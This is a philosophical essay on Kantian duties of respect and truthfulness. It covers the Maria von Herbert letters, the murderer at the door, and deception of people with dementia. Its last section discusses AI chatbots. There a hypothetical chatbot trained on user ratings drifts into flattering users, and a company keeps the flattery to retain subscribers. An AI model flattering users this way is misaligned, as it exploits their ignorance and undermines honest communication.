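Kant counts arrogance among three vices that violate respect for others. It is the demand that other people think little of themselves compared with us. An arrogant man wants respect from others that he refuses to give them. Kant thinks such a man is himself servile, because he would not expect others to grovel unless he were ready to do the same if his luck changed.

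Kant defines defamation as spreading, for no good purpose, something that damages a person's honour. It can be defamation even if it is true, so there can be a duty to keep quiet about a truth. He treats slander, which a court can punish, separately. He worries partly about the audience, because people who hear enough of each other's faults may come to despise everyone.

To ridicule someone is to make fun of his faults, real or invented, in order to deprive him of respect. Kant distinguishes this from banter among friends, and he allows a person to answer an insolent attack with a joke.

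Sensen (2014), in *Respect Towards Elderly Demented Patients*, reads arrogance, defamation and mockery as a progression. An arrogant person thinks he is worth more than others, a defamer makes that attitude public, and a mocker enjoys seeing someone humiliated. All three fail to follow the maxim of not exalting oneself above others, which Sensen takes to be the core of Kantian respect.

Defamation fits the two conditions least well. The conditions protect the hearer, but defamation wrongs the person being talked about, who isn't part of the conversation. Someone listening to gossip may know exactly what the speaker is doing and be free to leave.

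### The letters of Maria von Herbert

Kant himself once failed in this duty. *Duty and Desolation* (Langton, 1992) reconstructs the case from his correspondence. In August 1791 he received a letter from Maria von Herbert, a young Austrian who had studied his work closely. Her brother had left home for two years to study Kant's philosophy, and their household had become a centre for discussing it.

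Herbert wrote to Kant that she had offended a man she loved by a long-standing lie, which she had now confessed. The man still offered her friendship but no longer loved her. She said she would have killed herself if she hadn't read Kant's work, which had convinced her that it would be wrong to kill herself to escape her torment. But she had also read his moral philosophy, and "it doesn't help a bit". She begged him to answer, and told him that if he didn't, he would be breaking his own imperative.

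Her letter impressed Kant, and he asked a friend what to do. The friend urged him to reply and to turn her mind to other things. In his draft, from the spring of 1792, Kant promises her "a pure moral sedative". He says that friendship calls for complete openness, but that fear of contempt makes people hold something back, which is different from lying. He asks whether she regrets the lie or only the confession. If she regrets confessing, he says, she regrets having done her duty. He tells her that the man's affection will return in time, and that if it doesn't, it was more physical than moral. He describes his reply as a sermon made up of instruction, penalty and comfort, and doesn't mention suicide in it.

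Herbert did not reply for more than a year, and Kant asked a mutual friend how she had taken his letter. She then wrote again, in January 1793. She explained that her lie had not covered up a vice. She had kept something back for the sake of the friendship, because she could foresee how much the truth would hurt. The man had since offered her the closest friendship again, but she found it pointless. She felt "a vast emptiness" inside and around her. She found morality too easy, because nothing tempted her to break its rules. She wanted to die, and although her sense of morality was clear about everything else, she could not tell from it whether she was allowed to. She hoped to visit Kant in Königsberg and learn how his philosophy had led him to live. She also asked him to be specific, since she already understood the general points.

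Kant didn't answer. In the same month another friend, J. B. Erhard, told him that Herbert had "capsized on the reef of romantic love". Erhard said she had given herself to a man who misused her trust, and had then told her new lover about him. On 11 February Kant numbered her two letters and Erhard's, and sent them to Elisabeth Motherby, the daughter of an English merchant he knew. He called Herbert an ecstatic little lady and wrote of her "curious mental derangement". He said Motherby was too well brought up to need the letters as a warning, but they might make her feel her good fortune more keenly. He added that some expressions referred to his works and would be hard to follow without an interpreter.

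Herbert wrote once more, early in 1794, again about visiting him and about her wish for death. She killed herself in 1803.

### Engaging with a person and managing her

Langton analyses the case using a distinction from the philosopher P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment". In ordinary dealings we hold each other responsible, so we resent people who hurt us on purpose and feel grateful to those who mean to help. Strawson calls this being involved with a person. We can also take an objective attitude and see someone as a thing to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". We don't resent a thing, such as a rock we stub a toe on, or try to reason with it.

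Langton imagines a neighbour who keeps twisting her windscreen wipers into knots. She goes to his door to ask him to be reasonable, but he answers with incoherent abuse, and she realises that he is a badly shell-shocked veteran. Her indignation turns to alarm, and she now sees him as a hazard to avoid, like the local canal when it floods. Strawson thinks that engaging with someone as a person who can reason and viewing him with detachment are deeply opposed attitudes. He also thinks that people can move between them, and that they often become detached from friends and students when involvement gets tiring.

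In his reply of 1792, Kant addressed Herbert as "my dear friend". He reprimanded her, which presupposes that she could have acted better, and he gave her arguments. By February 1793 he saw her as unfortunate rather than guilty, and he treated her letters as symptoms. Langton says he had forgotten his own duty to look for the truth in other people's errors. He was also using Herbert as a means, because she had written to ask for help and he turned her letters into a lesson about romantic love without her knowledge.

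Kant failed the knowledge and power conditions when he passed on Herbert's letters, because she neither knew about it nor could stop it. Passing them on was probably also defamation by the standard he published four years later. If he had instead written to tell her that he thought she was deranged and would show her letters to a friend's daughter unless she objected, he would have met both conditions. She could still have complained that he hadn't taken in what she wrote.

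Herbert's second letter objected to Kant's theory. Kant had argued in the *Groundwork* that a man who has lost all taste for life, and preserves it only from duty, shows moral worth. Herbert was in nearly that position and found nothing admirable in it. She reasoned that if moral credit comes from resisting temptation, a person with no desires left earns none. Langton thinks this seriously challenges Kant on one reading. On another, which the philosopher Barbara Herman defends, contrary desires only make it easier to tell that someone is acting from duty. Kant could have replied that way, or conceded the point. By Langton's account, Erhard's diagnosis was wrong, since the letter describes an absence of passion, not an excess of it.

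In Kant's defence, Herbert may have been ill, and an argument about moral worth might not have helped her. Treating her as a medical case excused him from answering her. But if he sincerely thought she was ill, her talk of dying was a reason to get her some care, and he did nothing to help her get it.

Langton also asks whether Herbert was wrong to deceive the man she loved. By keeping him ignorant, Herbert stopped him from choosing the courtship he was really engaged in. But she lived in a society that valued women partly for their virginity, and the truth was likely to make him see her as used goods rather than as a person. Korsgaard allows people to depart from the ideal when they are dealing with evil. Langton extends this to Herbert and concludes that she may even have had a duty to lie, out of respect for herself. Korsgaard doesn't endorse that conclusion. One difficulty with it is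 that Herbert was managing the man, by predicting how he would react and controlling what he knew to prevent it. Her prediction was right at first, but he later came back to her as a friend, knowing everything.

### Marshall's four dimensions

Knowledge and power may not cover everything a speaker owes a hearer. Colin Marshall, drawing on Kant, distinguishes four dimensions of respect in communication. Each is a strong default that an emergency or mutual agreement can set aside.

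Sincerity means saying what one honestly thinks and feels, without lies, bullshit or exaggeration. It overlaps with the knowledge condition, but a speaker can meet either one without the other. A fundraiser who keeps quiet about his commission may mean everything he says and still leave the donor ignorant of what she is paying for. Someone who gushes over a present he obviously dislikes is insincere, even though he deceives nobody.

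Non-interference means not getting in the way of other people's projects, for instance by wasting their time. Of the conditions for respectful communication, power is the closest to it. A manager who sends her staff a four-page message about the new printer leaves them free to delete it, so they have enough power. To avoid interfering, she would also have to cut the message to a paragraph before sending it, so that nobody needs to delete it.

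Receptivity is a willingness to take in ideas and corrections from the other person. A hearer who can object gets something like this from the speaker, but the speaker can accept a refusal without learning anything from it. Frank's engineer lacks receptivity, as Kant did when he read Herbert's second letter.

Self-respect, in which the speaker recognises and expresses his own value, corresponds to neither condition. A junior doctor who begins every opinion with "I'm probably being stupid" deprives her listeners of nothing. Zhao (2026), in *Self-Respect Is Incomplete Without Respect for Others*, argues that self-respect is still tied to the other dimensions of respect, because the dignity a person respects in herself is the same dignity everyone else has. Zhao also thinks that mockers lack self-respect, since their sense of worth depends on having a victim and an audience. That must be true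 of some mockers, but others seem secure and are just cruel. Their mockery is still wrong by the argument about shared dignity, which doesn't depend on their psychology.

The four dimensions together still leave out the rank a speaker gives the hearer, the subject of Kant's three vices. Suppose the engineer accepts Frank's correction and thanks him, but then tells the room, "If even Frank can spot it, we'd better fix it." She is sincere and receptive, wastes nobody's time and values herself, but she has ridiculed Frank and treated him as beneath her.

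### A conspiracy theorist

Derek tells his sister Jean that he believes the American government faked the moon landings. His evidence is that the astronauts' photographs show a black sky with no stars. Kant's advice works well here, because the photographs really don't show stars and Derek is right to expect an explanation. His mistake is to assume that a camera records whatever a person would see on a clear night. The astronauts were photographing brightly lit ground, with exposures too short to pick up faint stars. If Jean tells him this, she treats him as someone who noticed something and drew the wrong conclusion.

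He may reply that NASA invented the explanation about exposures. If he dismisses every answer this way, Jean can reasonably decide that argument won't change his mind on this subject, but she needn't decide that he can't reason. He may be an electrician who traces faults all day by ruling out one cause after another. She could fairly ask him, as she could anyone, what evidence would make him doubt his theory.

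Derek's reasons may also have little to do with photographs. Marshall argues that people often hold political beliefs for personal reasons, such as keeping their friends. If Derek runs a moon-landing forum where he has met most of the people he likes, Jean may be tempted to stop discussing the photographs with him and start explaining why he holds his belief. She may be right about the forum's influence, but she would be taking the objective attitude towards him. Marshall, in *Why is persuasion so hard*, recommends approaching people with humility and recognising their need for self-respect. Jean can do this by giving Derek a way to change his mind about the photographs without having to say that he has wasted ten years.

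Galley considers offering someone reasons an essential way of recognising his rational agency. But Kant's duties of respect are mainly negative, so Jean must not call Derek an idiot, though she doesn't have to keep arguing with him indefinitely.

### A psychotic episode

Suppose now that Nina has come to believe, over three days without sleep, that her neighbours are sending her threats through the radiators. Her brother Paul visits her. He can't treat this belief as he would a mistake about photographs, because explaining how pipes expand may not change her mind, and she may decide that he is part of the plot.

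Kantian theory offers limited guidance on this case. Korsgaard, following the political philosopher John Rawls, notes that ideal theory assumes people are rational and able to manage their own affairs, and leaves serious mental disturbance to a separate theory for non-ideal conditions. Hill also says that mentally incompetent people need special treatment when it comes to full rights and responsibilities.

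Sensen argues that the requirement to respect others comes from a command of one's own reason, not from a valuable feature one must first find in them. On this view, Paul owes Nina respect however well she is reasoning, though her condition affects how he should show it. This interpretation of Kant is controversial, but it has the practical advantage that people don't have to prove how well they reason before others stop looking down on them.

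There is usually something true to find, even here. Nina may be hearing a real knocking, and she is certainly frightened. Paul can say, "I don't hear any threats, but I can see you're terrified. Do you want to sleep at mine?" He neither laughs at her nor agrees with her, and he asks a question she may be able to answer. He may also have to take her car keys. Since people can move between Strawson's two attitudes, he can manage the danger from her driving and still take her word about whether she wants soup. Langton's alarm at her neighbour was reasonable on the doorstep, but it would be less reasonable for her to still refuse to listen if he came round a month later to apologise.

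### When generosity becomes pretence

Korsgaard writes that respect means treating someone "as if he were using his reason" and giving him the benefit of the doubt about how well he uses it. The words "as if" suggest that respect could conflict with sincerity. If Jean must suppose that Derek has good reasons regardless of the evidence, she may have to pretend to believe it.

Most of the time it doesn't, because the duty only requires her to suppose that Derek has what *he* takes to be good reasons, and people who hold a belief nearly always do. She can act on that supposition by asking him for his reasons, without expecting them to be good.

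Good manners don't create the conflict either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes respect as mere behaviour, such as keeping to a speed limit, from respect as an attitude. Jean can behave politely while thinking Derek is talking nonsense. In Gregory's translation, Kant calls courtesy and gentleness in disagreement "only tokens", but says they encourage real virtue. He adds that they deceive nobody, because everyone knows how little they are worth.

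That defence fails when the hearer doesn't know that the words are a convention. Sensen discusses Betsy, a woman with dementia who forgets each day that her husband is dead and asks her caregiver when he is coming back. Sensen suggests that Kant might regard a comforting falsehood as a conventional part of caring for her, like signing a letter "your obedient servant". But Betsy would believe the caregiver, whereas the person who receives the letter knows that the phrase is a formula. Convention therefore doesn't justify the falsehood, though something else might.

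Charity can also turn into pretence when the hearer improves on what someone said. If Derek says, and means, that nobody has been to the moon, and Jean tells the table, "What Derek really means is that governments should be more open," she is attributing to him a sensible opinion he didn't express. If she asked him whether that was his view, he would say no.

The most common pretence is asking for reasons with no intention of considering them. Jean says "That's interesting, why do you think so?" and thinks about tomorrow's shopping while Derek explains. The pretence works only because Derek thinks she is listening, so it fails the knowledge condition as well as the duty of respect. She would treat him better by saying that she has heard about the stars before, thinks he is wrong and doesn't want to go through it again tonight.

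## When the conditions may be set aside

Jean loses very little by telling Derek that she doesn't want to discuss the moon again. But in the best-known case in Kantian ethics, the murderer at the door, honesty may get a man killed.

In 1797 the French writer Benjamin Constant complained that a certain German philosopher thought it a crime to lie to a murderer who asked whether his intended victim was hiding in our house. Constant's translator identified the philosopher as Kant. Timmermann (2025), in *Introduction*, points out that Kant had not defended this view in print, but Kant accepted it as his own and argued for it in the essay *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*. (Philosophers call the case "the murderer at the door", though neither man mentions a door.)

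The example was already old when Kant discussed it. Augustine told of a bishop who hid a man from the emperor's messengers and said, even under torture, that he would neither lie nor betray him. Augustine advised anyone asked about a particular hiding place to answer, "I know where he is but I will never point it out." Kant rules out such replies by stipulating that the householder must answer yes or no.

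Constant holds that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that harms others. Kant answers that truth isn't a possession that some people can have a right to and others not. A speaker can owe only truthfulness, which means saying what he believes, and he owes it to everyone. If the householder truthfully tells the murderer that his friend is inside, and the murderer finds the friend, Kant thinks the householder has harmed his friend by accident but hasn't wronged him.

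If the householder lies, he must answer for whatever follows. Suppose he says that his friend is out, not knowing that the friend has just slipped away. The murderer leaves, meets the friend in the street and kills him. Kant thinks a court could hold the householder responsible for the death, because neighbours might have caught the murderer if he had stayed to search the house.

### Whom the lie wrongs

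In the loan example, the lie wrongs the person who hears it. Kant argues differently about the householder who lies to the murderer. He says the householder does "no wrong to him who unjustly compels me to speak". The lie wrongs mankind, because the liar does what he can to make people's declarations worthless, and rights based on contract depend on declarations. The murderer's ignorance of what the householder is doing therefore plays no part in the essay's argument, although many readers assume that Kant is reusing the loan argument and so protecting the murderer's agency at the victim's expense.

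Varden (2010), in *Kant and Lying to the Murderer at the Door . . . One More Time*, defends a legal reading of this kind. On her account, the essay concerns what a court may enforce. A lie usually takes nothing from the hearer, who is free to ignore it, so it wrongs him in law only if it damages his reputation or cheats him in a contract. But a liar shares responsibility for what happens when someone acts on the lie. If he sends a stranger the wrong way into a dangerous district and someone robs her there, he is partly responsible. Varden says the householder who tells the truth has stayed out of the quarrel. That description is odd, since he has told a murderer where to find his victim, but her point that a court should not punish him for it is easier to accept. She also denies that anyone had to be truthful to Nazi officers, because the regime was not a legitimate public authority.

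Wood (2011), in *Kant and the right to lie*, argues that Kant uses "declaration" as a technical term for a statement whose truth others are entitled to rely on, such as testimony in court. A murderer would hardly ever be entitled to a declaration, so a false answer to him would usually be a mere falsehood and break no duty of right. In his lectures, Kant says something similar about an enemy who seizes a man by the throat and demands to know where the man keeps his money. Wood concludes that the lie would be wrong only if the householder could not avoid making a declaration and the murderer had not extorted it.

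This makes Kant's principles more reasonable, but it fits the essay badly because Kant says there that the murderer unjustly compels the householder to speak. Timmermann adds that reading the essay as about law doesn't remove its absolutism, because Kant is just as strict about lying in his ethics. He calls the argument about contracts "woefully inadequate philosophically" and traces it to a 1750 pamphlet by the theologian Johann David Michaelis.

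The argument that allowing exceptions to truthfulness undermines trust holds for testimony in court. Wood imagines a witness who swears to tell the truth unless the case proves sufficiently like that of the murderer at the door. A jury would be right to ignore everything he said. But a bank's customer can rely on its contracts even if she knows the manager would lie to a murderer.

### Lying to a deceiver

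Korsgaard thinks that lying to the murderer fails to treat him as an end, but that a good person would do it anyway. She begins with the formula of universal law, which she reads as a test of whether an action would still achieve its purpose if everyone in the same circumstances did it. A false promise to repay a loan fails this test because nobody would then lend money on such promises, but a made-up story told as a joke passes because it can amuse people who don't believe it.

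Suppose the murderer says that he is the friend's cousin and has news from home. If everyone lied to murderers, he would know that they did. But he would still believe the answer, because he thinks the householder takes him for a cousin. Even if the householder had announced beforehand that he would say whatever was necessary to hide people from murderers, a murderer who trusted his disguise would believe him. Korsgaard concludes that the lie is permissible, though she admits that its maxim "did not so much pass as evade" the test.

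The lie is still wrong under the formula of humanity, since the murderer can't assent to it. But Korsgaard also uses the idea of humanity to explain why the householder may resist. The murderer is trying to use the householder's honesty as a tool, and nobody has to submit to that. In his lectures, Kant calls a lie told in such a situation "a weapon of defense".

The argument so far shows only that the householder may lie. Korsgaard gives two reasons why he should: he has a duty to help people in danger, and he owes it to himself not to let his honesty be used for evil. Neither is a duty of justice, so if he tells the truth, the murderer alone commits the murder and nobody may punish the householder as an accessory.

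This defence depends on the murderer's methods, not his purpose. Korsgaard thinks this is mostly an advantage, because it doesn't allow people to lie to anyone whose aims they dislike. But the defence also seems to allow lying to the philanthropist who disguises his search for suitable people as a survey. A woman who doesn't meet his criteria but discovers what he is doing could get some of the money by lying. Her lie would work even if everyone told it, because he thinks she believes the survey is real.

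Korsgaard accepts that her argument doesn't forbid this lie. She says only that the woman has no moral reason to tell it, and would do better to tell the philanthropist that she knows what he is up to and finds it sneaky. Korsgaard concedes more than she needs to. The money would otherwise go to someone who met the criteria and hasn't deceived anybody. The philanthropist's trick may weaken his own complaint about the lie, but it doesn't weaken that person's.

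### The ideal as a rule and as a goal

Korsgaard still has to explain how a lie can violate the formula of humanity and yet be what a good person would do. She takes her answer from Rawls, who divides the theory of justice into two parts. Ideal theory describes a perfectly just society, assuming that everyone will act justly and that conditions make such a society possible. Non-ideal theory deals with what to do when these assumptions are false.

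Rawls's strict conception of justice requires equal liberty and opportunity, and doesn't let a society trade them for wealth. His more general conception allows an inequality only if it benefits everyone, especially those who have least. In a country so poor that equal legal liberties would make no real difference to most people, he would permit a temporary inequality that helped make those liberties worth having. The strict conception then becomes a goal to work towards, but the society must still follow the general one without exception.

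In Korsgaard's theory, the formula of humanity serves as the strict conception and the formula of universal law as the general one, which applies even in the worst circumstances. People should live by the formula of humanity in their daily dealings. When doing so would make them tools of evil, it becomes a goal, but it still helps them choose among the available methods. For example, Korsgaard thinks it would be "cleaner" to kick the murderer off the porch than to lie to him, if the householder could do it without seriously hurting him.

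Korsgaard rejects the simpler theory that people may lie when the consequences of honesty would be very bad. She objects that it leaves them to guess how bad is bad enough, and that if very bad consequences justify a lie, it is hard to see why slightly bad ones don't. She instead takes Kant's treatment of war as her model. Kant lets a nation fight rather than be overrun by its enemies, but he wants it to fight under rules that have peace as their long-term aim.

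### Objections to the two-level theory

Timmermann objects that the argument about deceivers makes the right to lie depend on whether the murderer is devious. In the traditional examples, the murderer is quite open about his intentions. In a German children's book of 1792, a captain storms into a room, sword in hand, looking for a servant he suspects of stealing his dog. It would be strange if the people in the room were allowed to lie to the captain only if he had hidden the sword first.

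Pruss (2001), in *Lying, Deception and Kant*, makes the same objection using the example of Gestapo officers, whose intentions everyone knew. He says that Korsgaard's account forbids lying to murderers who make no secret of what they want. This overstates her view, because she says in a footnote that the householder should refuse to answer such a murderer but may lie if the murderer extorts an answer by force.

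However, the footnote is hard to reconcile with the rest of Korsgaard's theory. If everyone lied to the Gestapo about people in hiding, the officers would stop believing anyone, so the lie seems to fail the one test supposed to apply everywhere. Korsgaard could reply that the householder's purpose is to conceal the truth, and that the officers would learn nothing by asking if they believed nobody. But they would then search the house, which a successful lie might have prevented.

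Pruss also thinks Kantians miss a difference between lying and other deception. A woman running from a murderer drops her handkerchief on the left-hand road and takes the right-hand one. The murderer relies on the handkerchief and not on her word, so she hasn't invited his trust and betrayed it, as a liar does. Korsgaard can defend the trick, since she allows people to resist force with deception. But her test gives her no reason to think lying to him would be worse, because both the trick and a lie depend on his ignorance.

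In *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, Pruss (2000) argues that even the lie to a disguised murderer fails the universal-law test. Korsgaard's argument that the lie passes works if the householder's maxim is to lie to people he believes are murderers, but Pruss thinks the maxim is simply to lie to murderers. If this were a universal law, the murderer could reason that people always lie to murderers and that he is a murderer, so the householder will lie to him however good his disguise is.

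Pruss supports this by arguing that people's maxims normally concern the facts, not their own beliefs about the facts. Someone who values learning from the wise wants teachers who are wise, not teachers she merely believes are wise. Similarly, a neighbour who wanted to help the householder act on his maxim would help him find out who was really a murderer.

This seems right about what the householder cares about. But people can follow his maxim only when they recognise a murderer. For the false cousin's reasoning to be sound, people would have to lie even to murderers they didn't suspect. Pruss accepts this, and says we should imagine the lying as a law of nature, not as something people do because they have adopted the maxim. But a world where people lie to apparent cousins for no reason is a poor guide to whether everyone could do what the householder is doing, so Korsgaard's version of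 the test is more natural.

In *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics*, Kahn argues that Korsgaard's position on lying raises a problem for her account of autonomy. Korsgaard holds that acting morally means acting autonomously, on principles one gives oneself, and that this standard is inherent in action, just as the aim of providing shelter is inherent in building a house. She argues separately for the formula of universal law and the formula of humanity. The first argument starts from the fact that anyone making a choice has to think of herself as free. The second starts from the claim that people take their ends to be good, and traces that goodness to the power of rational choice.

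If both formulas are built into every action, it is unclear why the householder should follow the formula of universal law when the two conflict. Korsgaard says the formula of humanity is stricter, because every action that violates the formula of universal law also violates the formula of humanity, while some actions violate only the formula of humanity. Kahn infers that, for Korsgaard to be consistent, her argument for universal law must be weaker than her argument for humanity and must support a weaker kind of autonomy.

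A minimum standard ought to demand less than an ideal, so this isn't a contradiction in itself. But in Korsgaard's later work the standard demands too little. Kahn quotes her as accepting that the law of a free will, which she there identifies with universal law, could be the law of an egoist, or of someone who acts on whatever he wants at the moment. A standard that everybody meets can't establish what the householder must never do. Korsgaard's essay on lying relies on a more demanding version of the formula, which, on Kahn's account, her argument from freedom doesn't support.

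The philosopher Tamar Schapiro makes room for exceptions in a different way. As Wood describes her view, a duty that depends on a shared practice can lapse when some participants have made the practice a sham. Her *Kantian rigorism and mitigating circumstances* (2006) argues that actions can be right or wrong in themselves and still become corrupted in bad circumstances. People answer callers' questions honestly as part of a practice of helping each other, and the murderer exploits that practice to find someone to kill. This explains the exception without ranking the two formulas. But *The Constitutive Approach to Kantian Rigorism* objects that Schapiro's approach is too permissive. The philanthropist's survey shows why someone might worry about this, since it is a sham too.

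### Deception that the hearer agreed to

Poker players can deceive each other without an emergency to justify it. A player who bets heavily on a bad hand wants the others to think he has a good one. Considered alone, the bluff depends on their ignorance, but they all know that bluffing is part of the game, and they can fold or go home. As with Joan's training calls, it makes more sense to judge the whole arrangement. The players understand it and control their part in it, so it meets the two conditions rather than setting them aside. A player who marks the cards, however, relies on ignorance that the others never agreed to.

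The conditions may also be set aside for a magician who says "This is an ordinary pack of cards", because his audience has come to be fooled. This exception would not cover him if he spoke privately to a widow after the show and offered to pass on messages from her husband.

In a typical placebo-controlled trial, researchers tell participants that they will be randomly assigned the drug or a placebo and won't know which they are taking. The participants know what information they lack and why, and they can leave the trial. Nobody has to lie to them. A doctor who gives a patient a sugar pill and calls it a painkiller may produce a similar effect, but the patient hasn't agreed to take a pill that might be a placebo.

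A surprise party is less straightforward. Suppose Priya once told her husband she would enjoy one. Three years later he tells her they are having a quiet dinner with his boss, but twenty friends are waiting at the restaurant. Saying she would enjoy a party isn't the same as giving him permission to lie, though between spouses it may come close. Even if she had said "Please throw me one, and lie to me if you have to", she would, like the patient who authorised her doctor's lies, be unable to refuse this particular lie, whereas a poker player can fold.

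Here it is more accurate to say that Priya has waived the knowledge condition. Her husband can cite her earlier permission if she complains, but it doesn't put her in a position to assent to what he is doing now. The permission has to meet both conditions, so it would be invalid if he had tricked or bullied her into giving it. It also covers only what she had in mind, which presumably did not include an invented illness in the family.

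She must also be able to withdraw her permission. If she comes home after a terrible day and says, "Promise me there's nothing planned tonight, I can't face people," she unknowingly withdraws it. Her husband should tell her about the party, even though the cake has already arrived.

### Hearers who cannot weigh what they hear

In the *Republic*, Plato asks whether a man should return weapons to a friend who left them with him for safekeeping and has since gone mad. The speakers agree that he shouldn't, and that he may also lie to his friend. He may do so because the friend can't use the truth sensibly, not because the friend is an enemy.

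Korsgaard's theory has some room for such cases. She lets people treat the ideal as a goal only in "evil circumstances", but elsewhere she counts natural misfortunes such as serious mental disturbance among these. Still, her minimum standard, the universal-law test, gives these hearers very little protection, and less than it gives others, because they are the easiest to deceive. A lie fails the test if people would stop believing it once everyone told it. But small children keep believing in the tooth fairy although nearly every adult they know goes along with the lie, and a woman who forgets each conversation can believe the same lie every day.

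Kindness alone doesn't justify setting the conditions aside either. In a passage that Timmermann quotes, Kant remarks that someone who tries to base truthfulness on the harm that lies do has argued for a duty of benevolence instead. Likewise, showing that a lie does no harm, or some good, doesn't show that it respects the hearer. The speaker needs a reason to think that this hearer can't make use of this truth, not just that it would upset her.

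A four-year-old whose dog has died will be upset, but she can understand that he is dead and isn't coming back. If her parents say he has gone to live on a farm, they are mostly sparing themselves an unpleasant conversation, and she may ask to visit him. They can tell her that he died without describing the vet's needle. A child can understand what matters to her about the situation without knowing everything an adult would ask about. She will be able to ask for more as she grows older, so it is reasonable to prefer answers that her parents won't have to take back.

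Betsy, who has dementia and asks each day when her husband is coming home, will not be able to ask for more information later. If her caregiver says that he is dead, Betsy hears it as news, grieves, and forgets it by evening. One purpose of telling people the truth is to let them use it in running their lives, and Betsy can't remember this truth long enough to use it. That is a much better reason for telling her a comforting falsehood than the claim that such falsehoods are merely conventional.

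The caregiver often won't need to lie. She can say "You're missing him", or ask how they met, and Betsy may be happy to talk about that instead. If only a direct answer will calm her, "He's not here just now" is less elaborate than a story about a late train, though it too is meant to mislead. It would be worse to keep Betsy in her chair until the end of the shift by promising that he will be back at six, because that lie would be for the caregiver's convenience.

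Betsy's incapacity is also limited to certain questions. She may be able to decide whether she wants a bath, and a caregiver who tricks her into one takes that decision away from her. If she says one lucid morning, "Harold's dead, isn't he? Don't fob me off," she has shown that she can think about the question, and she should get a true answer. Korsgaard's warning about lies told for people's own good then applies again, because a caregiver who lied would be deciding for Betsy something she could face herself.

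### After a justified lie

A speaker who was right to lie may still have duties that arise from the lie. Kant exaggerates when he holds the householder responsible for consequences that nobody could have foreseen, but he is right that lying makes the householder responsible for more than silence would. If the householder tells the murderer that his friend ran to number 12, he endangers the people there and must warn them at once, so a vaguer lie would have been better.

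A householder who lies to a murderer to protect a friend still owes the murderer something, though less than usual. The lie was justified only as a means of protecting the friend, so the householder may not also exploit the murderer's trust by selling him a worthless car. He probably doesn't owe the murderer an apology for the lie.

Korsgaard thinks that the householder may reasonably regret the lie even though he was right to tell it. She takes up the British philosopher Bernard Williams's complaint that utilitarians have to regard such regret as irrational, since by their standard the person did the best thing available. On her view, people identify with the ideal and are sorry when they can't live up to it. But regret would be "inappropriate and obsessive" when everyone understands an exception to be part of a practice, as with the accepted excuses for not keeping a promise, so a poker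 player has no reason to regret a bluff.

When a lie has deceived someone who meant no harm, the speaker usually owes her the truth once the reason for the lie has gone. Researchers who have misled volunteers about the purpose of an experiment should explain the real purpose afterwards and let them withdraw their data if they object. Parents who told a child during an air raid that the noise was thunder can tell her what it was when she is old enough. The explanation can't give her the choice she missed, but it lets her object if she would rather have known.

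Nobody can usefully explain anything to Betsy afterwards. The caregiver can tell Betsy's daughter what she has been telling Betsy, and ask whether Betsy ever said how she would want people to answer her. And if the caregiver lies mainly because she has eleven other residents to look after and no time to sit and talk about Harold, the home's managers ought to hire more staff.

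## When the speaker is an AI system

The home's managers might buy a chatbot instead. It could talk to Betsy about Harold all afternoon and, each time she asked for him, reply that he wasn't there just now. If that reply misled her, it isn't obvious who would be responsible.

Kant's duties bind beings who act on maxims. If the chatbot has no maxims, it can't wrong Betsy. But its makers and the managers still can, because they decided what it would tell her or didn't bother to find out. Korsgaard's two conditions apply whatever the chatbot is, since they concern what Betsy knows and can do. Korsgaard's test applies to somebody's plan, which for a chatbot is usually a company's. The company's staff can ask whether the product would still do what they want if users knew how it worked and could stop it.

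Suppose a company trains its chatbot on users' ratings, users prefer flattering replies, and the chatbot starts flattering everyone without anyone having planned it. At first the company is only careless, like the stranger who didn't bother to think before giving directions. But if a manager notices and keeps the flattery because flattered users renew their subscriptions, the company is relying on users not knowing why they get so many compliments.

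### Almotahari on respect and assertion

All this assumes that the chatbot has no part in respecting anyone. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, gives an argument for that assumption. He concludes that the language models of early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, couldn't even make assertions:

1. A cooperative speaker must have "discursive respect" for the hearer.
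2. These models can't have discursive respect.
3. So they can't be cooperative speakers.
4. To make an assertion, a speaker must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that the best examples of human assertion do.
5. Only something able to speak cooperatively can pass on knowledge in that way.
6. So these models can't make assertions.

The first premise combines Grice's account of conversation with Darwall's recognition respect. Someone has discursive respect for a hearer if she tends to give the hearer's goal in the conversation proper weight when deciding what to say, and acts accordingly. If a woman asks a stranger at a station whether he needs help, and replies that she was only curious when he says yes, she lacks discursive respect for him.

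Almotahari defends the second premise indirectly. When two people are working together and one takes proper account of the other's goals, the other ought to do the same, or he is "mooching". So if a chatbot had discursive respect for its users, they would owe it the same in return. But they don't seem to. A man who walks away while his friend is mid-sentence owes her an explanation or an apology, but he owes a chatbot nothing if he closes the browser tab while it is still answering. Almotahari infers that the chatbot had no discursive respect for him, and suggests that it lacks a kind of vulnerability, because disrespect can make a person feel small but can't do that to a language model.

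The fourth and fifth premises concern what it is to give one's word. If Joan learns that Peter didn't care whether his answer was right, his word no longer gives her a reason to believe him, though she may have other evidence. A chatbot might still be a good source of knowledge, but in the way a reliable clock is. Some philosophers object that an airport announcement informs passengers equally well whether a person or a computer makes it. Almotahari replies that a person's announcement, unless she is reciting it mindlessly, conveys knowledge partly because she is trying to get things right for the passengers.

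The reciprocity argument is the weakest part. Mooching is unfair because the other person has gone to some trouble, or had something to gain from the exchange. If helping is no trouble for a chatbot and it has nothing to gain, a user could owe it nothing even if it did give his goals proper weight. Almotahari accepts that an adult can have discursive respect for a small child without the child owing any in return. The example of the closed tab may also show only that most people already believe chatbots don't care about them, which is what he is trying to prove.

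He argues more directly that developers train models to produce plausible continuations of a text, whether or not they are true. That describes the first stage of training. In later stages, developers can reward correct answers, so this argument has less force against a model trained heavily for accuracy. It remains doubtful whether such a model cares about getting things right for anyone.

If Almotahari is right, a chatbot can't lie, because a lie is a kind of assertion. But people can deceive each other without asserting anything, for example by turning a signpost round. If a company sets up its chatbot to tell customers that a room is the last one available when forty are free, the company has deceived them, whether or not the chatbot asserted anything.

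### Monti's linguistic machines

Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, reaches a similar conclusion from Habermas's theory. He argues that a chatbot can't stand behind its advice as true, appropriate and sincere, as Ruth's surgeon could. It has no experience of the world to check a statement against, and it isn't one person among others. On his view it also has no inner life, so it has nothing to be sincere about.

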